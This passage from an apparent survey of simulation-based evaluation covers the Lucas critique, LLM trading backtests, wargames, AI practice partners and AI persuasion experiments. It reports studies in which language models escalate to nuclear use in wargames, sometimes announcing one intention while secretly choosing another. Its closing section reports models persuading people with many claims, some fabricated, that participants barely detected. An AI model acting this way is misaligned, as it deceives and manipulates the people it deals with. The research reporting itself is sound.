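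The funds may change their behaviour too, perhaps by selling on a less predictable day. The economist Robert Lucas set out the general argument, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model describes the decisions that people find best in their circumstances. Those decisions change systematically when the circumstances people plan around change, so any change in policy will change the relationships in the model. Lucas was writing about government policy, but the argument also applies to a trained program whose policy becomes part of other people's circumstances.

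In Lucas's notation, the next state of the economy is

y_next = F(y, x, θ, ε)

where y is the present state, x is what the government does, ε is chance and θ describes how people behave. Economists estimated θ from past data, then held it fixed while they simulated new policies. Lucas replaced it with θ(λ), where λ stands for the rule that the government follows. Data from a single rule reveal θ for that rule only.

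His best-known example concerns inflation. When prices rise unexpectedly, each firm partly mistakes the general rise for higher demand for its own product, so it produces more. Suppose output rises by half a percent for every percentage point of unexpected inflation. In a country used to 2% inflation, a year of 4% then raises output by 1%. A government that sees this in the records might aim for 4% every year. But once firms expect 4%, output returns to normal.

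A model can make good short-term forecasts and still fail in this way, because the forecasts depend on the government keeping roughly to its old rule. A simulated customer that reproduces past sales calls well has the same limitation, because its replies are based on calls made before people dealt with the new bot.

### Modelling goals, or letting the simulated people adapt

Lucas's own remedy was to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule. A model that includes what firms want and expect can calculate how they would respond to a rule they have never faced. With this method, Lucas calculated that a tax credit for investment might stimulate the economy several times more than an existing study had suggested. But he thought the method would work only if people understood the new rule. When a government changes its behaviour without explanation, people learn about the change gradually and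 unevenly, in ways nobody can forecast.

For simulated negotiation, this remedy means giving the other side goals and letting it work out its own replies instead of copying them from a record. Getting the goals right is the hard part, since even the simulated players in Park and colleagues' economic games pursued money too consistently.

Another approach is to let the simulated people learn during training. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), a Salesforce project, simulated workers who gathered materials, traded them and built houses, and a government that set income taxes. Both sides learned by reinforcement learning, so the government could not rely on the workers keeping their old habits. Some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, but the government's policy still scored 16% higher than a well-known formula from tax economics on a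 combined measure of equality and productivity.

The researchers then tried a tax schedule from the simulation on paid participants in a version of the game. It balanced equality and productivity about as well as the economists' formula, and did better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The policy was therefore usable with real people, but it lost the clear advantage it had shown on the main measure in simulation. Letting simulated workers adapt avoids the error of assuming that people never change, but those workers may still adapt differently from people.

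Agent-based market simulators apply the same idea to trading. In *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1997), each simulated trader had a set of forecasting rules and replaced the ones that failed. The price settled close to the value economic theory predicts when traders revised their rules slowly, but faster revision led to bubbles, crashes and bursts of heavy trading, as in real markets. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) later built *ABIDES*, a simulated exchange that supports tens of thousands of traders. A new strategy's orders enter the same queue as everyone else's and move the price, so the simulator can represent the cost that the month-end backtest missed.

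These simulators improve on a backtest because the simulated traders respond to the strategy being tested. But many different populations of traders can produce similar bubbles and price swings, and those populations may respond differently to a new strategy.

### Language models as traders

Language models can trade by reading prices and news and choosing what to buy. Developers usually test them on past data, which raises a version of the contamination problem from surveys, since a model's training data may cover the years being tested. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training data ended. But memory didn't obviously help it trade, since its forecasts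 from the same market data were no better when the data included the companies' names.

A backtest can also let a strategy trade on news before it was published. If a company reports good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes, a careless backtest matches the headline to that date and lets the strategy buy at the 16:00 price. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched to prices by date, the rule gained an average of 0.32% per trade. When it could use each headline only after publication and had to wait for the next market opening to trade, it lost 0.067%.

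Testing a strategy on past data from companies that are well known today also lets in information about the future. Wang's benchmark uses 56 American companies that are large today. Investing equally in all of them would have gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, partly because the list leaves out companies that later shrank.

Many early successes came from short tests on a few famous shares. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a backtesting system called FINSABER to check these results. They reran FinMem, a trading program that gives a language model a memory of past events, on four shares over the same six months as the published results. The table shows total returns.

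| Share | FinMem as published | Rerun with GPT-4o-mini | Rerun with GPT-4o | Buying and holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% | −20.5% |
| Netflix | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% | 43.1% |
| Amazon | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% | −13.3% |
| Microsoft | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% | 21.2% |

The reruns may differ from the original in details such as trading costs, which earlier studies often left out. But the two reruns also differ greatly from each other, which shows that six months of trading can establish little. Li and colleagues then tested such programs over two decades and more than 100 shares, including those of companies that had since left the market. The advantages reported earlier shrank considerably. This is fairly strong evidence against the earlier claims, because the models had probably read about most of those years, and any useful memory would have raised their scores.

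Wang's own benchmark covers the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising one of 2026. It separates each return into *exposure*, what the program would have earned just by holding the market and certain types of share, and *alpha*, the remainder, which could reflect skill. In 91 runs with six models, no alpha was statistically significant, and the average was −2.3% a year. An alpha below about 14% a year would have been too small to detect in a single run, so the average is better evidence than the individual results. The models' choices did about as well as random picks from the same industry on the same day. The models favoured shares with good news, but removing the headlines didn't lower their returns.

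In both studies, language models were too cautious when markets rose. When markets fell, FINSABER's programs lost heavily, while all six of Wang's models lost less than the index in 2022. Wang's models did so by keeping more than half of their money out of stocks, which takes no skill at picking stocks.

In live tests, programs cannot know what happens next, and some of these tests have produced better results. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that language-model programs could trade profitably in real time. The most consistent one gained 8.61% on Tesla and 9.45% on the drug company BioMarin, with Sharpe ratios of 1.39 and 1.96. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day test, found that models' scores on ordinary AI tests poorly predicted how well they traded.

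Live tests are still vulnerable to luck. Over 50 trading days, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2, and the expected best ratio among ten independent traders with no skill is about 3.5. Unlike a backtest, a live test can't be rerun over the same days to check the result. Wang found that two runs of one model over the same period, differing only in their random settings, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

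Wang's six models were small to mid-sized, so a stronger one might find profits they missed. If many investors used that model, they would compete for the same shares, and its backtest results would again overstate what it could earn.

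## Wargames, role-play and policy exercises

A government preparing for a war or a nurses' strike has few comparable cases on which to test a plan, but it can simulate the event with people playing the parts. A *wargame* simulates a military conflict, while a *policy exercise* may simulate a wildfire or a trade dispute.

The organisers write a scenario and give each team a role. In military games, Blue is usually the home side and Red the opponent. In each move, the teams discuss the situation and submit their decisions. An *umpire* then does the job of a simulator, ruling on what happens and describing the new situation. The umpire may be a single expert or a large staff with computer models, and may follow fixed rules or rely on judgement. After the last move, everyone meets for a review, where players explain what they were trying to do and can dispute the rulings.

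Exercises can give officials practice in making decisions, reveal problems that planners missed, or forecast what the real parties will do. An exercise can succeed at one of these and fail at another. For example, a far-fetched scenario may expose a real weakness in a plan, but it is of little use as a forecast.

### Two famous cases

Between the world wars, officers at the US Naval War College repeatedly played out a war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz had studied there and later commanded the Pacific Fleet. He said after the war that the officers had gamed it in so many ways that nothing surprised him except the kamikaze attacks near the end.

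Nimitz's remark is weak evidence that the games could forecast. Players who try enough versions of a war will cover almost everything that later happens, but they still won't know which version to expect. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor caught the fleet unprepared despite all those games. The remark is better evidence that the games gave officers useful practice, but it is a winner's recollection, and the Japanese navy also rehearsed its plans in wargames and lost.

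The organisers' rulings largely decided the result of Millennium Challenge 2002. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an experiment that combined simulated forces with more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations to assess whether a joint force could carry out a new kind of rapid campaign. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the cost at $250 million.

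Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led Red. Early in the exercise, Red's simulated missiles and small boats sank 16 Blue warships. The organisers refloated the ships and carried on. They also ordered Red to turn on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, and not to shoot at aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. Van Riper's report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), warned that such limits could affect the evaluation of the new concepts. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged that the constraints had ensured a Blue victory.

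Refloating the ships made sense for practice, because thousands of people had come to rehearse a campaign that would otherwise have ended early. But it discarded the exercise's most important result for testing the campaign plan. Even if Red's victory had stood, it would not have proved that the plan would fail in a real war, because the missile hits came from a computer model.

The National Security Archive quotes a journalist who believes Van Riper's findings foreshadowed the problems of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But a reader who knows how that war went can easily pick out the warnings that came true and overlook the rest.

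Neither case shows what would have happened without the game. To find out, researchers would need to compare the commanders who played with similar ones who faced the same war without playing. They could test forecasts more easily by recording the predictions from every game before the events and counting how many came true. Otherwise people tend to remember the games that resembled later events.

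### Role-play as a forecasting method

Ordinary disputes are easier to study than wars because they are more common and usually end in a decision that researchers can look up. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared forecasting methods on six real conflicts, combining new experiments with earlier ones by J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues.

Role-players, most of them university students, usually worked in groups with one person per role. Each read a description of their role, then one of the conflict. They improvised until they reached a decision or ran out of time, often within an hour. Other participants read about the conflict and used their *unaided judgement* to pick the most likely outcome from a list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same. The 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, the 290 unaided judges produced 207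 and the 21 game theorists produced 99. The table shows how often each method predicted the real decision.

| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seek financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a distribution partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
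| Steel company managers disagree over an investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's board decides what to do about a disputed drug | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **28%** | **37%** | **64%** |

Students with no special knowledge therefore forecast these decisions better than strategy experts did. Matching people to suitable roles made little difference in the steel case. Five of the eight groups whose organisers had done this forecast the decision correctly, compared with five of the other nine.

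The likely reason is that a judge has to guess a whole chain of reactions, while role-players produce them one at a time. Imagining the other side's position without acting it out seems to help much less. In *Role Thinking*, Green collected 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students who had only thought about each party's view, and the forecasts were about as accurate as guesses.

In a follow-up, *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) covered eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-players were right in 62% of 105 forecasts, game theorists in 31% of 102, and students using unaided judgement in 32% of 357.

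In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued that the 2002 study's design favoured game theory and that role-play's real advantage was probably larger. He supplied much of the study's data, so he is not an independent critic. But the game theorists' lead over unaided judges did depend on the drug company conflict, where only one side was in the room. In the other five conflicts, the game theorists averaged 28% accuracy, the same as guessing.

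The study may also underrate game theory. Green invited 558 game theorists and got forecasts from only 21. When economics students rated the explanations for evidence that the forecasters had applied game theory, the average score was 2.2 out of 10.

The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The drug company conflict alone accounts for 83 of the 158 role-plays, and repeating one conflict doesn't show that the method works on others. Still, role-players beat the unaided judges in all six conflicts, which would have about a 1 in 64 chance of happening if the two methods were equally good.

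These results suggest that a simulation can reproduce how a dispute ends even if its actors are amateurs. But the actors were human, and each conflict had only a few decision-makers and a short list of possible outcomes, which is rarely true of work inside an organisation.

### Language models as players

Language models can play a wargame hundreds of times, which would be hard to arrange with people. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models in charge of simulated countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. No people played the same game, so the results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than human players would have been.

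In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with people. They gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis in which a US carrier group meets many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams advised the president on how to respond and when to use a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of six in the same game.

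GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The oldest model was the closest to the experts by this count, although it was also more likely than the newer ones to fire on Chinese vessels. The simulated team members rarely disagreed with one another. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so a program practising on these teams would not have learned to tell a cautious adviser from a reckless one.

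In the second move, the president always used the weapon and it always misfired, whatever the team had recommended, so the experiment did not test how players deal with the consequences of their own advice.

These early studies used models that are now obsolete. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of MBA students in four exercises, on the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. For each country or organisation, the players picked one economic, one security and one political action. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but 16% to 33% of the time in the second. With three to six options per choice, random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time.

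The students heard and discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while the researchers asked the models for both rounds at once, so the drop doesn't prove that models lose track of a developing crisis. The study also had only one student group in each role, so it is unclear how often two groups of people would have agreed.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used no human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides publicly announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons appeared in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline. With a deadline, it became far more willing to escalate and won six of eight.

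Payne concludes that the taboo on using nuclear weapons does little to restrain these models, but the rules of the game could also explain their behavior. After each turn, a formula gave territory to whichever side had escalated more, in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but a player that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The models saw the results of every turn, so they could have learned that restraint led to losing territory. Chance also played a part, since two of the three times a model launched all-out nuclear war, the simulator's accident rule had turned a lesser action by GPT-5.2 into a full attack.

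Two other accounts suggest that a game's design strongly affects its outcome. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which the players wrote their own moves. The models avoided war when they set their own goals, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that nuclear use in model simulations was usually limited and that most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. In Payne's games, by contrast, one side always won.

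Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models also escalate because they learn from texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson admit that they have too few runs to separate this explanation from the effect of the game's objectives. Researchers could test the two explanations by having people and models play the same game under several scoring rules. If both escalated only when the rules rewarded it, the rules would be the better explanation.

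Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would fail to capture how strange people are.

### What a player can learn from an umpire

Suppose someone playing a health minister announces a hospital merger, and the umpire rules that the doctors' union will strike for two weeks and then settle. The player has learned what the umpire believes about unions. If the umpire has negotiated with unions for 20 years, that belief may be worth knowing, but the exercise adds no evidence about how unions behave. A program that practised in Payne's game would likewise learn the game's formula for territory, whether or not real opponents respond that way.

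The problem is smaller when other players supply the consequences. In Green's role-play of a nurses' dispute, the designer set one legal rule: groups that had not agreed after 30 minutes had to accept a mediator. As in Jakobi's robot simulators, the designer built an exact model only of what had a known rule, but here the five players supplied the rest, including each other's reactions and the final settlement.

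An umpired exercise can teach someone how a procedure works and how others react to an offer. It is less useful for learning about slow effects, such as whether hospital staff will still follow a new admissions policy a year later. The players do not live through that year, so an umpire has to decide what happens. The board game *Diplomacy* needs no such judgement, because its rules settle the result of every move.

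Mistaken rulings are harder to notice when a language model is the umpire, especially if similar models are also playing. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* warns that the model's output then determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. The model's errors in the two roles can reinforce each other, as they can when one model is both partner and judge in a simulated conversation. The paper argues that such games should not inform real plans without an auditable case for their safety, though they are useful for exposing failures in AI agents.

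*Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using the methods of traditional wargame umpires to improve AI judges. Another safeguard would be to have several umpires rule separately. If one expects the union to settle and another expects a six-month strike, the player at least learns that the outcome is uncertain. But umpires, like simulators, can all make the same mistake.

Many practitioners reply that these exercises were never meant to predict outcomes. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Green quotes, wrote in 1961 that analysis alone can't predict the outcome of such a conflict or map every route it might take. He thought games were useful because they generate this complexity for people to examine. On this view, an exercise succeeds if a minister leaves asking who has the authority to call off the strike, even if no strike ever happens.

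This is a good defence of exercises for people, who can question a ruling in the review and call the union the next day. It works less well for reinforcement learning, where a mistaken ruling becomes part of the reward. Developers could instead reward the program for identifying what it needs to find out before it acts. Someone who knows the institution would still have to judge which questions were worth asking.

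## How well people's simulated practice carries over to real encounters

Flight schools have trained people in simulators since before the Second World War, and they can measure directly how much of the practice carries over. The *transfer effectiveness ratio* is the number of hours in a real aircraft that a student saves for each hour in the simulator. Yoon (2019), who credits the psychologist Stanley Roscoe with the measure, gives a formula equivalent to

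TER = (C − E) / S

where C is the number of aircraft hours that students need without the simulator, E is the number they need with it, and S is the number of hours they spend in it.

Povenmire and Roscoe (1972), in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, measured the ratio with beginners at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer alongside their lessons in a light aircraft. An hour in the aircraft cost $22 and an hour in the trainer $16, including the instructor. The last column shows the net saving per student from trainer hours at those prices.

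| Trainer hours | Aircraft hours needed to pass | Aircraft hours saved | Ratio for all trainer hours | Ratio for the added hours only | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 | $66 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 | $38 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 | −$11 |

The first three trainer hours saved 45.42 − 40.26 = 5.16 aircraft hours, or 1.72 each. The next four saved only another 1.64, or 0.41 each. At these prices, a trainer hour has to save at least 0.73 aircraft hours to pay for itself, and Povenmire and Roscoe put the point where it stops doing so between the fourth and fifth hours. This decline isn't visible in the overall ratio because the large savings from the first hours keep the average up.

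The value probably falls because students first learn what the simulator teaches well, such as flying by instruments, and then have less to learn from it. Some of the course also has to happen in the air. Instructors needed about 25 hours of flying just to introduce everything in the final test, however quickly a student learned.

The figures cover only the 46 students who passed. A second measure, based on scores in regular flight checks, gave similar savings, but students varied so much that these savings could be due to chance.

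### Realism and training value

The same model of simulator can differ in training value from one experiment to another. In 1969, 11 hours in one model of trainer saved students 11.0 hours of flying, compared with 7.2 hours, by a similar standard, in the later experiment. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that the instructors' attitudes had affected the results. In 1969 the trainers were new and the instructors introduced them enthusiastically. By the second experiment the machines often broke down and the instructors had lost patience with them.

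Some expensive realism may also be unnecessary. Many airline simulators stand on a platform that tilts and shakes the whole cockpit. *Transfer of Training from a Full Flight Simulator vs. a High Level* (2018) describes an earlier trial in which six pilots qualified on a twin-engine turboprop after training only in a simulator that had no such platform and gave them a sense of motion in another way. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they would have learned faster with a platform.

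### Clinicians who practised with actors

Doctors and nurses often practise difficult conversations with *standardized patients*, actors who play someone with a particular illness and then comment on how the conversation went. Their skills are usually tested with actors too. *Training to Promote Empathic Communication in Graduate Medical Education* describes a trial with 149 hospital doctors in training. A workshop, followed for some by feedback at the bedside, led to a 33% increase in the number of good communication habits that observers counted. But observers counted these habits in conversations with actors, so the result doesn't show whether the doctors also used them with patients on the wards.

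In a 2013 trial, the physician J. Randall Curtis and colleagues went further and surveyed real patients. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the researchers randomly assigned about 470 trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to usual education or to eight four-hour sessions on talking about the end of life. The sessions included teaching, discussion, and practice with actors who played patients and relatives.

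The training improved clinicians' skills, but patients overall did not rate the clinicians' communication about end-of-life care higher. In the interview *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, Curtis added that the sickest patients did give the trained group better ratings. To the researchers' surprise, the trained group's patients had slightly more symptoms of depression, most noticeably when their doctor was a first-year resident.

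The 32 hours of training improved trainees' skills, but the gain did not reliably show up in what patients reported. Medical Xpress' *Simulation-based communication training does not improve quality of end-of-life care* (2013) suggests that the improvement may have been too small for patients to notice, or that trainees may have forgotten the training by the time they needed it. Another possibility is that the skills researchers scored were not quite the ones patients valued. Patients, unlike actors, also have to live with the news after a frank talk about dying, which might explain the depressive symptoms.

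Negotiation courses raise the same problem. Students typically bargain in pairs over an invented contract, and the instructor compares their scores. A better score in a second exercise shows that they have improved at classroom bargaining. To find out whether the course helped at work, researchers would have to compare the deals that trained and untrained staff make later. Those deals also depend on the market, the product and which employees chose to take the course, so a fair comparison would need random assignment.

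### Language models as practice partners

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether arguing with a language model prepares people to argue with a person. It used a theory of conflict that distinguishes discussing each side's needs, appealing to rules, and making threats. Before each reply, the program had GPT-4 choose one of these strategies, or one of a few related ones, and score how close the dispute was to a settlement. GPT-4 gave in too quickly without these steps, and hardly ever changed its position when it used only the score.

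All 40 participants watched a four-minute video about the theory and received a written summary. Half of them also practised with the program, which suggested alternative messages and showed how the other side might respond. The whole training lasted at most 25 minutes. Each participant then argued by text for ten turns with a researcher who didn't know which group they were in.

Participants who had practised with the simulator discussed the two sides' needs 3.0 times on average, compared with 1.5 for the others, and made threats or used other pressure 1.0 times, compared with 2.9. They did not do significantly better on a quiz about the theory. The participants knew they were arguing with a real person, a researcher who behaved much as the simulator did. Following earlier findings on how disputes escalate, the researcher opened aggressively, retaliated against threats and gave way after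 repeated cooperation. A colleague who takes every concession and then asks for more would be a harder test. The study counted the strategies people used but did not measure whether they got a better settlement.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors talk with a simulated patient for 10 minutes, practise with a second for 20 and then talk with a third for 10. Half of them could also read feedback from a language model trained on experts' comments. The table shows how much the share of messages with each feature changed between the first and last conversations, in percentage points.

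| Feature | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Good reflection of what the patient said | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Good questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

The simulated patients had instructions to resist advice, and both groups learned to give bad advice less often. But the patients reacted the same way whether or not counsellors showed empathy, and the counsellors who practised without feedback used less of it. Louie and colleagues suggest that the last patient also contributed to this decline, because it said less about its feelings and so prompted questions instead of empathy. That can't be the whole explanation, since the feedback group talked to the same patient and showed no decline in empathy.

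Reinforcement learning with such a patient would produce much the same result, because rewarded behaviour replaces unrewarded behaviour. Here, people reached that result in only 20 minutes. Those who practised without feedback also became more confident in their listening skills.

At least 88 of the 94 participants in that experiment found each patient authentic. A less convincing simulated patient appears to have taught more in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). She was an animated woman with incurable lung cancer, and some participants called her creepy. Participants rated her realism 3.4 out of 5 and the feedback after each conversation 4.7.

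In that trial, 26 students and clinicians spent 30 minutes with the virtual patient while 25 others read about the same skills. Before and after the training, every participant had a video call with an actor they had not met in training. The actor and four people who watched the recordings scored the calls. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 with the virtual patient and from 0.59 to 0.65 with reading. The difference between the gains was statistically significant, but the two groups finished with almost the same average. The virtual-patient group may have scored low at first partly by chance, in which case some of its larger gain would have happened anyway.

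### The role of feedback

In the largest of these experiments, practice without feedback helped very little. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people comforted an AI partner in three four-minute chats about troubles such as a lost job or a relative's cancer. Of those who only practised, 2.9% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9.0% of those who also watched two short videos, 21.6% of those with an AI coach and 26.3% of those with both. The coached participants gave less unwanted advice and asked more about how the other person felt.

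A language model scored the chats on the same six habits that the coach taught, so Kumar and colleagues had 150 other people read pairs of chats and choose the more empathic one. When the scores differed by ten points, readers picked the higher-scoring chat 93% of the time. But the coach raised scores by only 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the coached version about two thirds of the time, while the curve they fitted to the readers' choices gives about 58%. The readers judged transcripts rather than live conversations, and the partner who needed comfort was always an AI.

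Other trials rely on trainees' ratings of themselves. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation for Teaching Consultation Skills* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI patient with actors in training medical students. The students felt they had improved with both, but more with the actors. Such ratings are weak evidence, because Kumar's participants' ratings of how well they had shown empathy were practically unrelated to their scores.

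*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a five-week course with 25 psychotherapy students. After each simulated session, the software randomly chose how the student would review it. Students gave their highest ratings, 5.9 out of 7, when they compared individual replies with an AI's alternatives, but they asked fewer good questions in the next simulated session.

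The longest of the trials measured results with an ordinary medical exam. In *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026) followed 50 medical students, 22 of whom could practise with a simulated patient for three months on top of their normal teaching. Those 22 students' communication scores rose by 11.0 points from one year's exam to the next, compared with 6.1 points for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results were compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

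A simulated practice partner can also be too forthcoming. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes researchers who rehearsed interviews with simulated interviewees. One said the answers were so complete that she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions, whereas real people reveal things "bit by bit." The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study had the same fault. An interviewer who practises with such a partner learns little about drawing out someone who is cautious or brief.

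None of these trials with language models used a conversation with someone who had a real illness or grievance as the final test. The results with actors and the researcher in *Rehearsal* show that some habits carry over from practice with a program to conversation with a person. The Curtis trial is a reason to expect a smaller effect on patients.

### How far the comparison with AI training goes

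Trainee counsellors have been talking to people since childhood, whereas Povenmire and Roscoe's students had never had a flying lesson. When an AI coach recommends asking more questions and giving less advice, the trainees already know how to do both. A few minutes of practice can change how often people use a skill they have, which is much easier than learning a new one. Language models also start with some exposure to conversation, because their pretraining data includes an enormous number of written conversations. That makes them more like these trainees than the bargaining bots of 2018 were, though the trials can't show how much of a person's social experience reading can replace.

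The amount of practice differs even more. Louie's counsellors had one 20-minute practice conversation, while the buyer program that Liu and colleagues trained on Amazon products practised about 30,000 bargains. At 20 minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take a person about five years of full-time work. A program that practises for thousands of rounds has many more chances to find a simulator's rarer errors than a person who practises for half an hour. The student pilots' later hours in the trainer saved less flying time than their earlier ones, but the 2018 bot's 5,000 practice bargains made it worse at dealing with people.

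People can also doubt the simulator while they use it, much as players can dispute an umpire's ruling after a wargame. One counsellor in Louie's study complained that the simulated patient kept politely refusing every suggestion, when most real people would by then have pretended to agree just to end the conversation. Someone who notices this can ignore the lesson or check it with the next real client. A program that learns only from the simulator's rewards will keep adapting to a patient who never pretends to agree.

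## Persuasion and negotiation by general-purpose language models

A language model may have considerable social skill before it trains with a simulated partner. During pretraining, general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT-5 learn from political arguments, sales letters and advice on haggling. Recent experiments have compared these models with trained persuaders and negotiators.

### Models against expert persuaders

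*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their unidentified partner was either a person or a leading model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

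The human persuaders included ordinary participants and the best tenth of the 1,154 people who entered a persuasion tournament. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the proposals and had about eight hours of paid research time, and the best performer in each expert group won £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control group.

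| Persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the average AI.

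The fourth experiment measured donations because agreeing with a policy costs nothing. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Typing may have handicapped the canvassers if they were used to speaking with donors.

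The coaching was an attempt to close the gap. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they could argue with the AI, read its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They could also see how much each of those conversations had changed the other person's rating. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The feedback may have been too limited to learn from, since debaters averaged fewer than 20 earlier conversations each and a person's rating can change for many reasons besides the partner's choice of words.

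### Why the models won

The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds to reply. To test whether these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models wait as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

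The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people, since counting only accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%), and participants could barely tell when their partner had made things up.

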